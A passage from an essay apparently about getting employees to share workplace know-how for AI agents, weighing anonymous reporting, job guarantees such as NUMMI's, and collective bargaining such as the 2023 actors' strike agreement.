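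Promises not to punish workers for what they report are more credible when a third party keeps the records. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares anything. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. People file roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that many of them trust the arrangement, though the total doesn't measure how much they leave out.

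Anonymity of this kind works less well in a small office, where a manager may recognise a clerk from the customer she describes. It can also take away people's control over their data. Allwork.Space reports that Meta planned to separate the MCI recordings from employees' identities, and that it therefore could not find or delete any one person's recordings. Anonymity also doesn't protect workers' jobs, since an agent can use a tip without knowing who gave it.

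*Job guarantees* address that fear. The best-known example is NUMMI, a California car factory that General Motors and Toyota ran together from 1984. The company had agreed with the union to avoid layoffs unless its survival was at stake. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), Paul Adler describes how workers there timed one another with stopwatches and wrote the standard methods for their own jobs, which Roy's machinists would have thought foolish. When sales slumped in 1988, the company kept everyone on and used the spare time for training. NUMMI also chose its staff carefully, and many remembered General Motors closing the same plant in 1982, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain their cooperation.

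A job guarantee costs money if an agent halves the work, and a new management may regret it. At Xerox, headquarters used the technicians' radios as a reason to employ fewer technicians, contrary to the project group's intentions. A utility could limit its risk by promising that no clerk will lose her job to the agent for three years, and by cutting posts only when people leave. This would protect the clerks who share what they know, but not the people who might have filled those posts next.

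A clerk has little bargaining power on her own, because the utility needs only one colleague to explain the same trick. *Collective bargaining* removes that weakness and can turn a promise into an enforceable contract. The agreement that ended the American film and television actors' strike in 2023 required studios to obtain a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. Clerks could ask for similar terms for recordings of their calls, and where the law gives their representatives a say over monitoring, they could offer their agreement to it in exchange. Meta's petitioners won a pause button without a contract, but the recording stopped because of the company's own security failure.

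Bargaining is slow, however, and customers take no part in it. If the union withholds the rule on estimated bills until the utility signs an agreement, the woman whose bill doubled will keep calling every month in the meantime.
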